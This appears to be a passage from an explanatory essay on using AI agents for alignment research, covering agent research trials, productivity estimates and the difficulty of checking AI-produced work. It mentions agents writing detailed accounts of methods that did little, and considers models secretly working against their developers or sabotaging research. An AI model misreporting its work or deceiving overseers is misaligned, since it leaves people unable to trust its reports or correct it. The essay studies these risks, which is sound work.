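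Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research tasks without a score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs. One question, close to alignment research, was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The people who had spent months on the original papers then reviewed the agents' versions.

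They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas similar to the human researchers', but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent drew a general negative conclusion from a few failed attempts, which one reviewer called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

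More computing power would probably not have fixed the papers, because neither agent spent even half of its $3,000 budget. Criticism from AI reviewers did not help either. They raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra failed in much the same ways.

The agents did, however, do all the engineering. They fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced a few minor findings that interested the reviewers. Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. So the exchange rate was close to zero for a whole project but could be high for its engineering. By Amdahl's law, though, even instant engineering would only double the output of a researcher who spends half their time on it.

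Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Those biases could explain a borderline rejection, but they could hardly explain scores this low.

METR's latest tests show a similar divide. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both skills matter for alignment. Chen's agents, for example, could work only because people had already built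 the tests.

### Gains for people who use AI

For now, AI contributes to alignment research mostly through people who use it as a tool, so the relevant number is how much more a person gets done with it.

*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* is one researcher's account of work on parameter decomposition, which tries to break a neural network's weights into parts that people can understand. The researcher considered this work more conceptual than most safety research, but the team still spent much of a typical week on routine tasks: trying many variants of a method on toy models, looking at the results and adjusting the settings. The researcher thought that 6 to 12 months of improvements to the tools for directing agents, with no improvement in the models, could make this work three to five times as fast as a year earlier.

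Two months later, the researcher cut the estimate by more than half, to 1.5 to 2 times, because the same project had moved from toy models to real ones. Training runs that had taken less than an hour now took more than three hours, the measurements were harder to interpret, and the team spent more of its time thinking about which variants made sense.

If everyone in the baseline field of 600 gained as much as the lower estimate, AI would add the equivalent of 300 to 600 researchers. That would be a large gain for a small field, but "twenty years of research in six months" requires the equivalent of 24,000.

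Other estimates of individual gains from AI are similar, although they aren't specific to alignment. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) thought AI had made their work twice as valuable by March 2026, compared with 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier. METR suspects the answers are too high, and its own staff gave the lowest ones. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies a researcher is more than twice as productive, not eight times, because writing code is only part of the job. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

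Progress at Anthropic as a whole may have sped up by a similar factor. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises an 11-week METR assessment that found Anthropic's models improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The finding also concerns capabilities research, where progress is easier to measure than in alignment.

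Better measurements may be hard to get because fewer people are willing to work without AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that more software developers were refusing to take part in its experiments for that reason. Those who refuse may well be the developers AI helps most, in which case the experiments would understate the gain. Comparisons of an AI hour with an unaided human hour in alignment research will probably have the same problem.

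### Checking the results

An exchange rate between AI and human research is useful only if people can tell whether the AI's work is right. Suppose a researcher can check a week's research in a day. If all 600 people in the baseline did nothing else, they could check 3,000 researcher-years of AI work a year, so Greenblatt's 250,000 researcher-years would take them 83 years. To finish in the six months the AI took to produce the work, each person would have to check more than 800 hours of research every hour.

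People don't need to check everything when a trustworthy score identifies the best results. Chen and colleagues needed to examine only the winning methods closely, and Wen and colleagues found that verifying the agents' ideas was much quicker than coming up with them would have been. Checking is hardest where no such score exists.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment has many problems of this kind, which they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". These tasks have no clear standard of success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an honesty test on a weak model implies about a much stronger one. Researchers can't find out by giving the stronger model a chance to do serious harm. If researchers train agents to produce answers that people approve of, the remaining errors will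 tend to be ones people don't notice.

This could happen even if the agents were not trying to sabotage the research. A company might use each generation of AI to study whether the next one is safe, collect a lot of reassuring evidence, and confidently release a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues consider this worse in one respect than failing to find a solution, because a company that knows it has failed can hold the system back.

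Individual papers could all be sound and still add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each have a 30% chance of missing the fact that a model is secretly working against its developers. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, and there is a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong and makes all ten fail, the risk is at least 10%. Another thousand papers based on that assumption would add many researcher-years of work without reducing the risk below 10%.

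Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to share assumptions more than human researchers do, because copies of a model have the same weights and training data. They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that human reviewers aren't used to looking for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. In time, some of the AI systems' arguments may become too difficult for people to follow.

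Nobody has measured whether alignment research done by AI contains more undetected errors than research done by humans, and such errors are hard to count. The evidence from existing studies is mixed. Kirgis's reviewers easily recognised poor work, but Epoch AI's agents wrote detailed accounts of methods that did very little, and people discovered this only by checking the results.

Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks a large part of alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people can check with experiments or formal proofs, as they have done well in other fields. Conceptual work is harder to check, since people can often do so only by thinking about it. But AI systems that can do the experimental part could do a huge amount of work on better ways to check the rest. They could test methods for supervising AI, study how training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, and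 look for signs of deception. People can also examine how an AI system was trained and how it reached an answer, not just the answer itself.

Weak-to-strong supervision is an example of this approach. Anthropic hopes better methods for it would let researchers train agents to judge less clear-cut work. The experiment's designers could score it because they knew the correct labels, but a method that works there might also work where nobody knows them.

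Bowkis and colleagues accept that easier tasks could help in this way, but point out that someone must still judge whether success on them carries over to harder ones. Experiments also require judgement about what to test and how to interpret the results. Physicists abandoned the luminiferous aether, a substance that supposedly carried light, because later experiments contradicted it. In alignment, a mistake might not be discovered until a dangerous system has been released.

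Carlsmith's plan also depends on having enough time to improve the checks before companies rely on them for much stronger systems. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from real research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, then comparing how well the agents continue the work with how well people did. This would give a measure of the agents' research judgement relative to people's, though only on questions that people have already answered.
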